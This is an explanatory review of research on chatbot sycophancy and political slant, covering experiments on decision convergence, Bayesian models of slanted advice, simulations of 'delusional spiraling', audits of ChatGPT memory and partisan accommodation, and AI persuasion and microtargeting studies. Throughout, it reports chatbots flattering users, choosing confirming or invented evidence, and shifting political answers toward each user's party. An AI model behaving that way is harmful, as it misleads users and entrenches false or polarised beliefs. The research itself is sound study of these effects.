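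Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices apart, and only 10% predicted convergence at least as large as the actual result. They had just been asked about sycophancy, which may have encouraged them to expect harm. Almost three-quarters of the experts who predicted any convergence thought sycophancy would backfire, with more of it producing more convergence. Instead, more sycophancy produced less convergence.

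An earlier version of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* said that AI advice "depolarizes" choices, while the October 2026 revision says that it makes them converge. The newer wording is safer because most of the tasks were not political.

### Would users or companies choose more sycophancy?

The convergence might not last if users preferred more sycophantic chatbots and companies supplied them. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. The choice was incentivized, but it took effect for only 1% of participants.

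Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference that could be due to chance. The underlying model mattered more. People were about 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

These results seem to conflict with *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, in which a validating chatbot was much more popular than a neutral one. This may be because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that was already sycophantic with one that was more so. People may like some agreement without wanting more than ordinary chatbots already give them.

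The researchers also tested whether people seek AI advice mainly where it does the most harm. Before each chat, they asked participants whether they would rather use AI for that task or a later one. Participants were keener to use it for complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less keen for moral ones. They did not favour tasks in which the chatbot produced less convergence.

To see whether their standard chatbot was typical, the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less slanted than the standard chatbot, and all were less slanted than the more sycophantic chatbot. The slant showed no clear trend after 2024.

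The comparison makes it unlikely that people converged only because the standard chatbot was unusually mild. However, the comparison covers only each model's first reply to a short message. A model might become more agreeable over a long conversation, or when it has stored information about the user from earlier ones.

### How slanted advice can still inform

An adviser that usually agrees with people can still be informative, as long as it agrees more often when they are right. Suppose a user thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and their adviser supports the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 70% of the time if it is false. The adviser's support is then weak evidence for the claim, but its opposition is much stronger evidence against it, because the adviser is three times as likely to oppose the claim when it is false (30%) as when it is true (10%).

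A user who knows these rates can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence:

belief after support = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 66%

belief after opposition = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 33%

If 60% of claims like this one are true, the adviser will support 82% of all such claims. The user's average belief over many such claims stays at 60%, so the slant does not mislead the user on average.

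Now suppose the user wrongly thinks the adviser would support a false claim only 30% of the time. They will treat the adviser's support as much stronger evidence than it is, and their average belief will rise to about 70%.

To measure disagreement, we can add a second user who thinks the claim is only 40% likely and whose adviser favours their doubts at the same rates. The last row of the table gives the average gap between the two users' estimates, which is the same whether the claim is true or false.

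| | Users know the adviser's rates | Users think the false-case rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| First user's belief after support | 66% | 82% |
| First user's belief after opposition | 33% | 18% |
| First user's average belief | 60% | 70% |
| Gap between the two users (20 points before advice) | 19 points | 38 points |

The advice is the same in both columns, but it brings the users slightly closer together if they allow for its slant and nearly doubles their disagreement if they underestimate the slant.

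Conlon and Schwardmann offer a similar model. The AI has an honest but imperfect estimate of the best answer and shifts it towards the user's leaning by an amount β. The user expects a shift of β̂, subtracts it, and gives what remains a weight w in their decision. For two users who lean in opposite directions,

change in gap = w × [2(β − β̂) − initial gap]

If users expect the right amount of slant, the gap shrinks by the fraction w. The experiment's figures would then imply that people gave the standard chatbot's advice about a fifth of the weight. The gap grows only if the slant that users overlook is more than half the initial gap. Even fairly naive users can therefore converge, so the experiment does not establish that people recognized the sycophancy.

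Choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly (0.26 SD) than among those who used it less (0.10 SD), which Conlon and Schwardmann cite as evidence that experience helps people correct for the slant in AI advice. But the frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so their choices may have converged more because they gave the advice more weight, even if they were no better at spotting the slant.

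There is better evidence that the chatbots gave people useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, the standard chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 SD. Choices also converged more in conversations where it gave more facts or a larger share of opposing arguments, but not in longer conversations. These last patterns are only correlations, because the researchers did not randomly vary the facts or the length of the conversations.

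Companies may have reason to slant their AI's answers even when users know about the slant. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models users who know a company's policy for answering questions on which its AI is weaker than advertised, but who can't tell when they are getting such an answer. They therefore judge each answer by how likely it is to have come from an AI as good as advertised. In this model, truthful reporting is never the company's best policy, and the direction of the distortion depends on how users check the answers.

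### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider advice that contains no independent information about whether the user is right. In their model, a user tells the AI their guess about how something works and asks for more evidence. The sycophantic AI draws examples that would be expected if the guess were correct, whereas an honest AI would draw them from the real world. The user mistakes the sycophantic AI's examples for a fair sample.

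Each example fits the user's guess, so the user becomes more confident in it. The user reasons correctly from the evidence but misunderstands its source, so this can happen without wishful thinking. Across many users, the average probability given to each possible explanation stays the same, so the group gets no closer to the truth. Meanwhile, people who began with different guesses each become more confident in their own.

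Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by 2". The sequence 8-10-12 seems to confirm that guess, but 2-8-14, which also follows the rule, refutes it. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

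| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot in the last row was GPT-5.1 in its default manner, and its results were close to those of the chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Another version was told to praise participants' thinking but was given no instructions about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. This doesn't suggest that praise was the main problem. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

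The experiment is good evidence that a default chatbot can fail to show people the examples they most need. It does not show that people would have done better without AI, because every group used a chatbot. Wason's participants, who chose their own sequences, also tended to pick ones that fitted their guesses. Dropout in the chatbot experiment was also uneven. About 16% of those who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones.

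The puzzle also makes confirming examples unusually misleading, because a sequence can fit both the narrow guess and the true rule. Participants depended on the chatbot for new sequences and had little reason to question how it chose them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, people could ask questions and use what they already knew, and 38% of the standard chatbot's arguments went against the view they leaned toward.

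### Spirals of false confidence

Some people have become very confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. They simulated how sycophancy might cause these beliefs in a user who always follows Bayes' rule.

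The user starts out undecided between a true belief and a false one. In each of 100 rounds:

1. The user voices one of the two beliefs, with a probability that matches their current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true belief.
3. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence best supports the belief just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
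4. The user updates their confidence, and the next round begins.

A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of a belief by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4) each time they hear evidence for it. If they started at even odds and received twelve more messages for a false belief than against it, they would become over 99% sure of it, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. Each supportive message also makes the user more likely to voice the belief again and receive more support.

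The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and happened in half of conversations when every reply was sycophantic. In the other half, the user became equally sure of the true belief, because the chatbot supported whichever belief the user voiced first.

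Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. A single piece of true evidence favours the false belief 40% of the time. With two pieces to choose from, the chatbot can find at least one that favours it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who voices the false belief can therefore hear only true evidence, most of which supports that belief.

Warning users also helped. The researchers modelled an informed user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but has to work out how often the chatbot is being sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, though they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, the user could quickly detect the pattern and discount the replies. The informed user was more vulnerable to a chatbot that used only true evidence than to one that could invent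 evidence, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

This is compatible with the worked example, in which a user who knows the adviser's rates is not misled on average, because some users can be confidently wrong even when the average is accurate. Such cases must be rare among ideal users, who are wrong at most about 1% of the time when they reach 99% certainty. Real people may be confidently wrong more often. In two well-known cases, users continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic.

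In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, even when an unsuspecting user talks to a chatbot that always flatters, the user ends up certain of the false belief only half the time. Users who begin more confident of the truth spiral less often. These results do not support the claim in United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial scepticism.

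### Repeated use and political identity

| Model | How the AI slants its advice | What the user assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Shifts an honest estimate towards the user's leaning | The average slant | Choices converge on average |
| Batista and Griffiths | Draws examples from the user's own guess | No slant | Confidence grows without progress towards the truth |
| Chandra and colleagues, unsuspecting user | Sometimes supports whatever the user last said | No slant | Some users become certain of a false belief |
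| Chandra and colleagues, informed user | Same | A slant of unknown frequency | False certainty is rarer but still possible |

The models can all be right about different situations. If the AI's advice contains an honest estimate, users can recover some of it by allowing for the slant. But if the AI draws every example from the user's own guess, there is nothing to recover, and a user who realized this would ignore the examples.

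Repetition is central to both arguments for harm, but the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann barely tests it. Convergence was no weaker in people's last five tasks than in their first five, but each task was a new decision, and no chat lasted longer than four minutes. A spiral requires someone to return to the same belief with more confidence each time. The three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found no significant gain in certainty compared with a neutral chatbot, but it covered everyday personal matters rather than a single disputed belief.

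Neither experiment could rule out rare but serious harm. If a chatbot led one person in a thousand into a delusion, a study of 1,510 people would probably include only one or two such cases, which would hardly affect the average. The same rate among a billion users would lead a million people into delusions.

Political identity could also weaken the process that brought choices together. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views when their identity is at stake. A partisan might accept a chatbot's support but dismiss its opposition as bias. In the worked example, a user who knew the adviser's rates but ignored all opposition would end up with an average belief of 65% instead of 60%. But Batista and Griffiths note that strong political beliefs may be harder to shift in either direction, which would fit the small effects Rathje and colleagues found.

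## Do chatbots lean towards the user's party, and does a lean change opinion?

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants told the chatbot which way they were leaning before it gave any advice. In everyday use, a chatbot may also infer a user's politics from earlier conversations. ChatGPT's memory feature, for instance, summarizes past chats and uses them in later answers. This is a form of personalization, which means shaping a chatbot's answers around what it knows or infers about the user. If personalization led ChatGPT to describe an election differently to Democrats and Republicans, few users would notice, because each sees only their own answer.

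### ChatGPT with and without memory

Researchers at Princeton University looked for such differences in the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party and how they intended to vote, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's own account. Some were about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration or local election news. Others asked for voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas if one cares most about the cost of living.

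The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats matter because ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, so an answer with memory would differ from one without it even if memory had no effect. Two answers from the same setting show how much difference to expect from chance alone, and the researchers subtracted that amount:

effect of memory = average gap between settings − average gap within a setting

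Suppose two answers from the same setting differ in slant by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without it by 0.6 points. Memory would then account for only 0.1 points of that difference. A study that asked each question once per setting would have reported the full 0.6 points.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They rated all four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which ones had used memory. Memory changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than expected by chance, or about 0.1 points on this scale.

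With memory on, the chatbot's answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 SD, or a little under 0.1 points. The average would be about the same if one answer in twelve moved by a full point and the rest didn't change. If the shift is equally large for both parties, memory moves the answers given to Democrats and Republicans about 0.2 SD further apart.

Of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice, the judges counted only two that openly recommended a candidate. Both came from the half with memory on, but that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so they think the slant came from what the answers emphasized. The slant changed most on questions about the news.

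Two of their examples show that moving towards the user's party can make an answer either less or more balanced. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so the answer moved towards their party and became more balanced. This could happen often if ChatGPT's default answers lean left, as people on both sides have tended to perceive.

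The researchers warn that these results are preliminary and may change. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer found that AI judges' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. The audit's judges also compared four answers side by side, so they could detect differences that someone reading a single answer would miss. Turning memory off does not make a user anonymous, because ChatGPT often still has access to their name and approximate location. The audit therefore measures what memory adds, which may be less than the full effect of personalization.

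It also covered only ChatGPT. In the same week, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates, so other chatbots may recommend candidates more readily than ChatGPT does.

### Users who state their politics

Chatbots' answers can change much more when users state their politics outright. In an early example, Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 the user's political affiliation before asking it factual questions about public figures. Left-leaning users tended to receive more positive statements about figures on the left.

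Törnberg and Schimmel ran a much larger test in April 2026, described in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, multiple-choice questions that Pew had already put to the American public, so they could check whether each model's answers were closer to Democrats' or Republicans'. In some runs they added one sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

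| What the model knew about the user | Share of the 500 most partisan questions on which its answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Each range runs from the lowest of the six models to the highest. A single sentence changed every model's answers from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican. The sentence about a progressive Democrat had a smaller effect. On a finer measure of how far a model's answers are from each party's, the shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left. One reason is that the models already gave mostly Democratic answers, so they had little room to move further left.

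The models may have been following an instruction, since "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request to answer in the role of a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. They argue that it cannot explain all of it, because the models that leaned furthest left to begin with also moved furthest right, whereas models with firm left-wing commitments should have moved less. This argument is weak because it rests on six models, and because a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same conservative answer, whatever causes the shift.

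*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, from September 2026, deals with the objection better because its scripted users never named a party. They let their opinions slip in small talk, asked a question, then pressed twice for a direct answer. The audit covered six systems and 7,500 conversations. It counted any reply that took no position as a refusal, even if the reply set out both sides. On abortion, four of the systems behaved in quite different ways:

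| System | Behaviour on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Took a position with most users and moved it towards each user's view |
| Grok 4.3 | Moved towards conservative users' views but gave liberals centrist answers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without adopting their views |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Refused to take a position with anyone |

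All six systems agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can all accommodate people, and those that hold back on abortion do so because of how their developers built them. On climate change and Nazism, where the audit treated one answer as correct, five of the six kept to that answer whatever the user believed. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. Most of the systems therefore adapted their politics to the user mainly on questions with no settled answer. This limits the harm to accuracy, but people with different politics still get different answers to the questions that divide them.

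### Why memory has a smaller effect

Reversing a model's answers on most partisan questions is clearly a larger change than moving its slant by a tenth of a point, but the audits use different scales, so their results don't show exactly how much larger.

One likely reason is that memory often contains little about politics. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found it hard to put political views there on purpose. They opened new ChatGPT accounts and repeated statements such as "I prioritize gun control over gun rights" up to ten times, but ChatGPT stored none of them. It saved one persona's support for abortion rights only after eight messages of discussion, and it saved nothing from eleven messages in favour of gun rights.

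Once ChatGPT had stored some views, its answers to questions on other subjects did change. Its answers to the Republican persona mentioned the economy and local matters more, while its answers to the Democratic persona mentioned democracy and global matters more. The test was small, using eight questions and GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's memory has since changed. It now draws on past conversations even when users have not asked it to remember anything, so it may pick up political views more easily.

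The answer format also matters. Törnberg and Schimmel's models had to choose one letter from a list, so a slight shift in a model's inclination could change its answer. In a reply of several paragraphs, the same shift might only alter which argument comes first. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticizes an older bias test as similarly artificial, because its prompt was so restrictive that the model never declined to give an opinion.

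Models seem more neutral when they answer questions that people really ask. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put political questions from real ChatGPT conversations to five newer models from other companies. A panel of three AI judges rated 64–81% of each model's answers neutral, and ChatGPT's original answers fell in the same range. But all three judges agreed on only 52–64% of the answers, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences in AI-rated slant.

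### One model, several leans

Many published tests give each model a single score for political lean. Digital Trends reports that in the Washington Post's June 2026 test, even Arya, a chatbot that Gab markets around Christian and conservative values, frequently gave left-leaning answers. Such a score describes how a model answers someone it knows nothing about, so it is a poor guide to what the model will tell a conservative who has made their views clear.

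Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default left lean is partly sycophancy, as the models may take the questioner for a left-leaning academic. When asked to describe the person behind an unlabelled survey question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative.

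Another of their results counts against a strong version of this idea, in which the models lean left mostly to suit academics. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the user as an ordinary American or a retiree filling in a survey, the models moved right by only about 0.03 on the finer measure, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican on the same questions. Most of the left lean thus remains for users who reveal no politics, and they do not claim that it would vanish under a truly neutral prompt.

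A single score can also hide differences in how a chatbot answers different users. If a chatbot told liberals that abortion should always be legal and told conservatives that it should never be, its answers would average 5 on the September audit's scale from 0 to 10. A chatbot that gave everyone a balanced answer would get the same average. The audit found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives, a change that a single score could hide.

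A model's lean also varies by subject. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American voters and found that many of the models combined strongly partisan positions from both sides. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

### Chatbots told to take a side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot's political lean changes what users think. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a comparison group used a neutral version. Participants sent at least three messages in each of two tasks.

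In the first task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One was a topic conservatives usually favour, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve), and the other was a topic liberals usually favour, such as multifamily housing. The table shows how opinions changed compared with the neutral chatbot.

| Participants and topic | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
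|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative topic | Moved left | Moved right |
| Republicans, conservative topic | Moved left | No clear difference |
| Democrats, liberal topic | No clear difference | Moved right |
| Republicans, liberal topic | No clear difference | Moved right |

People moved towards the chatbot's side even when it opposed their own party. Chatbots that shared the user's politics also moved people in two of the four cases, which would be a concern if memory made answers more agreeable to the user. On liberal topics, the liberal chatbot moved people no further than the neutral one because the neutral one had already moved both parties to the left. The neutral chatbot may have done this because it leans left by default, or people may have liked these policies once they knew what they were. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it had no group without a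 chatbot.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, got the chatbot's feedback and made a final decision. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different things, such as fairness or security. The Princeton researchers likewise suspect that emphasis, more than tone, produces the slant in ChatGPT's answers.

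In Fisher and colleagues' study, about 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognized that it was biased, and they were influenced about as much as those who did not. This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that people changed their minds less after reading that ChatGPT was biased against their party. But those people read the warning before the conversation, so they could be on guard from the start. Someone who notices the slant halfway through may already have accepted some of the arguments. Fisher and colleagues also asked about bias only after the tasks, and they had too few participants to rule out that recognizing it gave modest protection.

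Fisher and colleagues are more hopeful about knowledge of AI, and suggest that teaching people about it would protect them from its influence. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people do changed their opinions less on the conservative topics, and there were faint signs of the same pattern in two parts of the budget task. But people who call themselves knowledgeable may differ from others in many ways, such as how firmly they hold their opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and found no sign that people familiar with language models were less influenced by them, so the suggestion has little support.

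### Chatbots left to answer naturally

Fisher and colleagues' instructions made their chatbots far more partisan than the products people use. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether a model's ordinary lean also changes opinions. Their 1,523 participants each considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers used models whose survey answers had been among the most liberal or most conservative. They instructed some of these models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic. They also included a chatbot instructed to present both sides and a condition with no conversation. After a three-minute chat, participants said whether they supported the proposal.

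| Comparison | Shift towards the model's side |
|---|---|
| All slanted models together | +3.5 percentage points |
| Models that answered naturally | −0.2 points |
| Extra effect of instructions to argue a side | +10.6 points |

Aldahoul and colleagues describe the overall effect of 3.5 points as at least as large as that of professional campaign advertising. In the studies they cite, the average advertisement moved votes by between 0.7 and 2.3 points. But the 3.5 points combine conversations with models that had instructions and models that had none, and the models with instructions account for all of the effect, so it doesn't measure how much an ordinary chatbot sways its users. Support for a policy proposal may also be easier to change than a vote.

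The null result for models that answered naturally is more informative than most because the researchers had decided beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter to them, and the data ruled out an effect of that size. The data still allow a shift of a little over one percentage point, judging by how odds convert to percentage points in their other results, and a shift that small could decide a close election.

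It is also unclear whether these models leaned at all during the conversations. The researchers chose them for their answers to survey questions, and a model that takes sides on a survey may present both sides in a chat. About half of the natural conversations ended on the side that the model's survey answers had favoured, which is what one would expect by chance. The experiment therefore shows that a model with a partisan survey score may not influence users, but it leaves open whether a mild slant in the conversation itself would.

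The study also did not test a lean towards the user. Participants did not tell the models their position beforehand, and the researchers assigned each model's side at random. But people's opinions shifted less when a model argued against their own party, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. If that holds up, a lean towards the user's party could change opinion more than an equally strong lean against it, though the researchers want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

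### From an audit to an election

Combining these studies gives only a speculative estimate of how many votes ChatGPT's memory moves. The Princeton shift of about 0.08 points on the judges' scale is roughly 3% of the distance from the middle of that scale to its end. If a chatbot that argues for one side moves opinion by about 10 points, 3% of that effect would be 0.3 points. If 40% of adults use AI for election information, the shift across the electorate would be about 0.1 points.

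This calculation is worthless, even though its numbers come from real studies, because it assumes that a thirtieth of the slant has a thirtieth of the effect. A slight change in emphasis might have no effect at all, or it might be more persuasive for its size than open advocacy because nobody notices it. The 40% is also the highest of several survey estimates, which range from 8% to 40% depending on how the question is asked, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project.

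The persuasion experiment also doesn't match the direction of the lean. A chatbot told to argue the liberal side did so with everyone, while memory moves answers to the left for Democrats and to the right for Republicans. Memory's effects on the vote would therefore largely cancel out, and most of these people would have voted for their own party anyway. Any real effect would be more likely to appear as a wider gap between the parties' opinions, or as greater certainty on both sides, and a count of changed votes wouldn't measure either.

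The laboratory studies are also limited because they measured opinions minutes after a single session. The effects of a campaign advertisement usually fade within days or weeks, but people return to the same chatbot repeatedly, which could renew a small effect or build on it. Researchers could measure this effect directly by randomly switching memory on or off in real users' accounts for the last two months of a campaign, then comparing the two groups' opinions.

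## Do arguments fitted to a person's traits or group persuade better?

ChatGPT's memory slightly shifts its political answers even when no one asks it to persuade. A campaign could use personal data deliberately by giving a model each voter's age, party and religion and asking for the argument most likely to persuade that voter. AI can change people's opinions without such data, so the cleanest way to measure how much the data adds is to have the same model argue for the same position with and without it.

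Many experiments leave unclear whether tailoring itself makes a message more persuasive. Some compare a message written for the reader's traits or group with one written for a different kind of reader. The matched message may do better only because the mismatched one puts people off, in which case a campaign could do as well by sending everyone the same untailored message. Other experiments compare an AI that tailors its arguments with a human, but the AI might be more persuasive because it argues better, regardless of what it knows about the reader.

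### Ads matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 people in total. The researchers asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT for short ads and appeals suited to a personality trait, a way of pursuing goals or a set of moral values. The prompts were simple, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone reserved and quiet. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. But most of the tests compared messages written for one kind of person with messages written for another.

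Only the last study included generic ads. The researchers already knew the personalities of its 297 participants and had ChatGPT write each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. Among the first ads people saw, the tailored Rome ad scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale of effectiveness. People who saw the tailored ad also said they would spend $117 more on the trip than those who saw the generic one. For the sneakers, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

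Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested political ads matched to a single trait, openness to new experiences. Participants in the UK rated ten ads for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. For real Facebook ads, ratings fell by 0.07–0.08 for each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader's openness and the ad's. For ads that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit more or less open people, they fell by 0.03, and GPT-3's versions showed no clear effect. In a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched ads.

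Simchon and colleagues estimate that a typical improvement in matching would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. However, they count anyone who rates the ad above the middle of the scale as persuaded, and a person can call an ad persuasive without changing their mind. None of these studies compared the matched ads with neutral ones.

### Tailored and generic political messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured people's support for a policy rather than their opinion of the message. GPT-4 wrote 200-word arguments about digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy for 8,587 Americans. Some participants read a generic argument. Others read one tailored to between one and nine details about them, such as age, education and party, or to the same number of false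 details. A control group read nothing.

| Argument | Average effect on support |
|---|---|
| Generic | +6.20 percentage points |
| Tailored to the reader | +4.83 points |
| Tailored to a false profile | +3.12 points |

The generic argument did best on average, though its lead over the tailored one could be due to chance. On sanctions against China the lead was clear, with 11.9 points for the generic argument and 7.3 for the tailored one. Using nine facts worked no better than using one.

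These averages show how the earlier studies could find an advantage for matching that would be of no use to a campaign. The tailored argument did somewhat better than the one for a false profile, though the difference was not significant. A researcher who had tested only those two might have concluded that tailoring was promising, but the tailored argument showed no sign of being more persuasive than the generic one.

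Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may be much the same for everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes that put readers off. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they tested one model with one style of prompt, and that tailoring might show an advantage with better methods. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

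### Debating GPT-4

The best-known evidence in favour of tailoring comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4 in a debate of about ten minutes. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to choose more convincing arguments.

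Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each type of opponent changed the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data. The 95% interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the results.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
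|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81.2% increase in odds does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81.2% more people. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 30% of people would agree with their opponent after debating a human:

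odds with a human = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

odds with GPT-4 and personal data = 0.43 × 1.812 ≈ 0.78

probability = 0.78 / (1 + 0.78) ≈ 44%

The share who agree would rise from 30% to 44%. Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive. This restates the same result (1.812 / 2.812) and does not mean that GPT-4 won over 64.4% of its opponents.

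The figure also combines the effects of tailoring and of replacing a human with GPT-4. Some researchers overlook this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of tailoring, and the odds were about 49% higher with the data than without it (1.812 / 1.219). That difference was barely significant (P = 0.04), and each version debated only 150 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

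In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further towards its side than a human did, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. Part of that gap may come from people convincing themselves, because participants tended to move towards the side they had argued for, except when they faced GPT-4 with personal data. Human opponents may have gained nothing from the data because they had no extra time to read and use it.

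### What makes AI conversations persuasive

A much larger set of experiments shows the relative value of personal data in persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. The researchers covered 707 issues and measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

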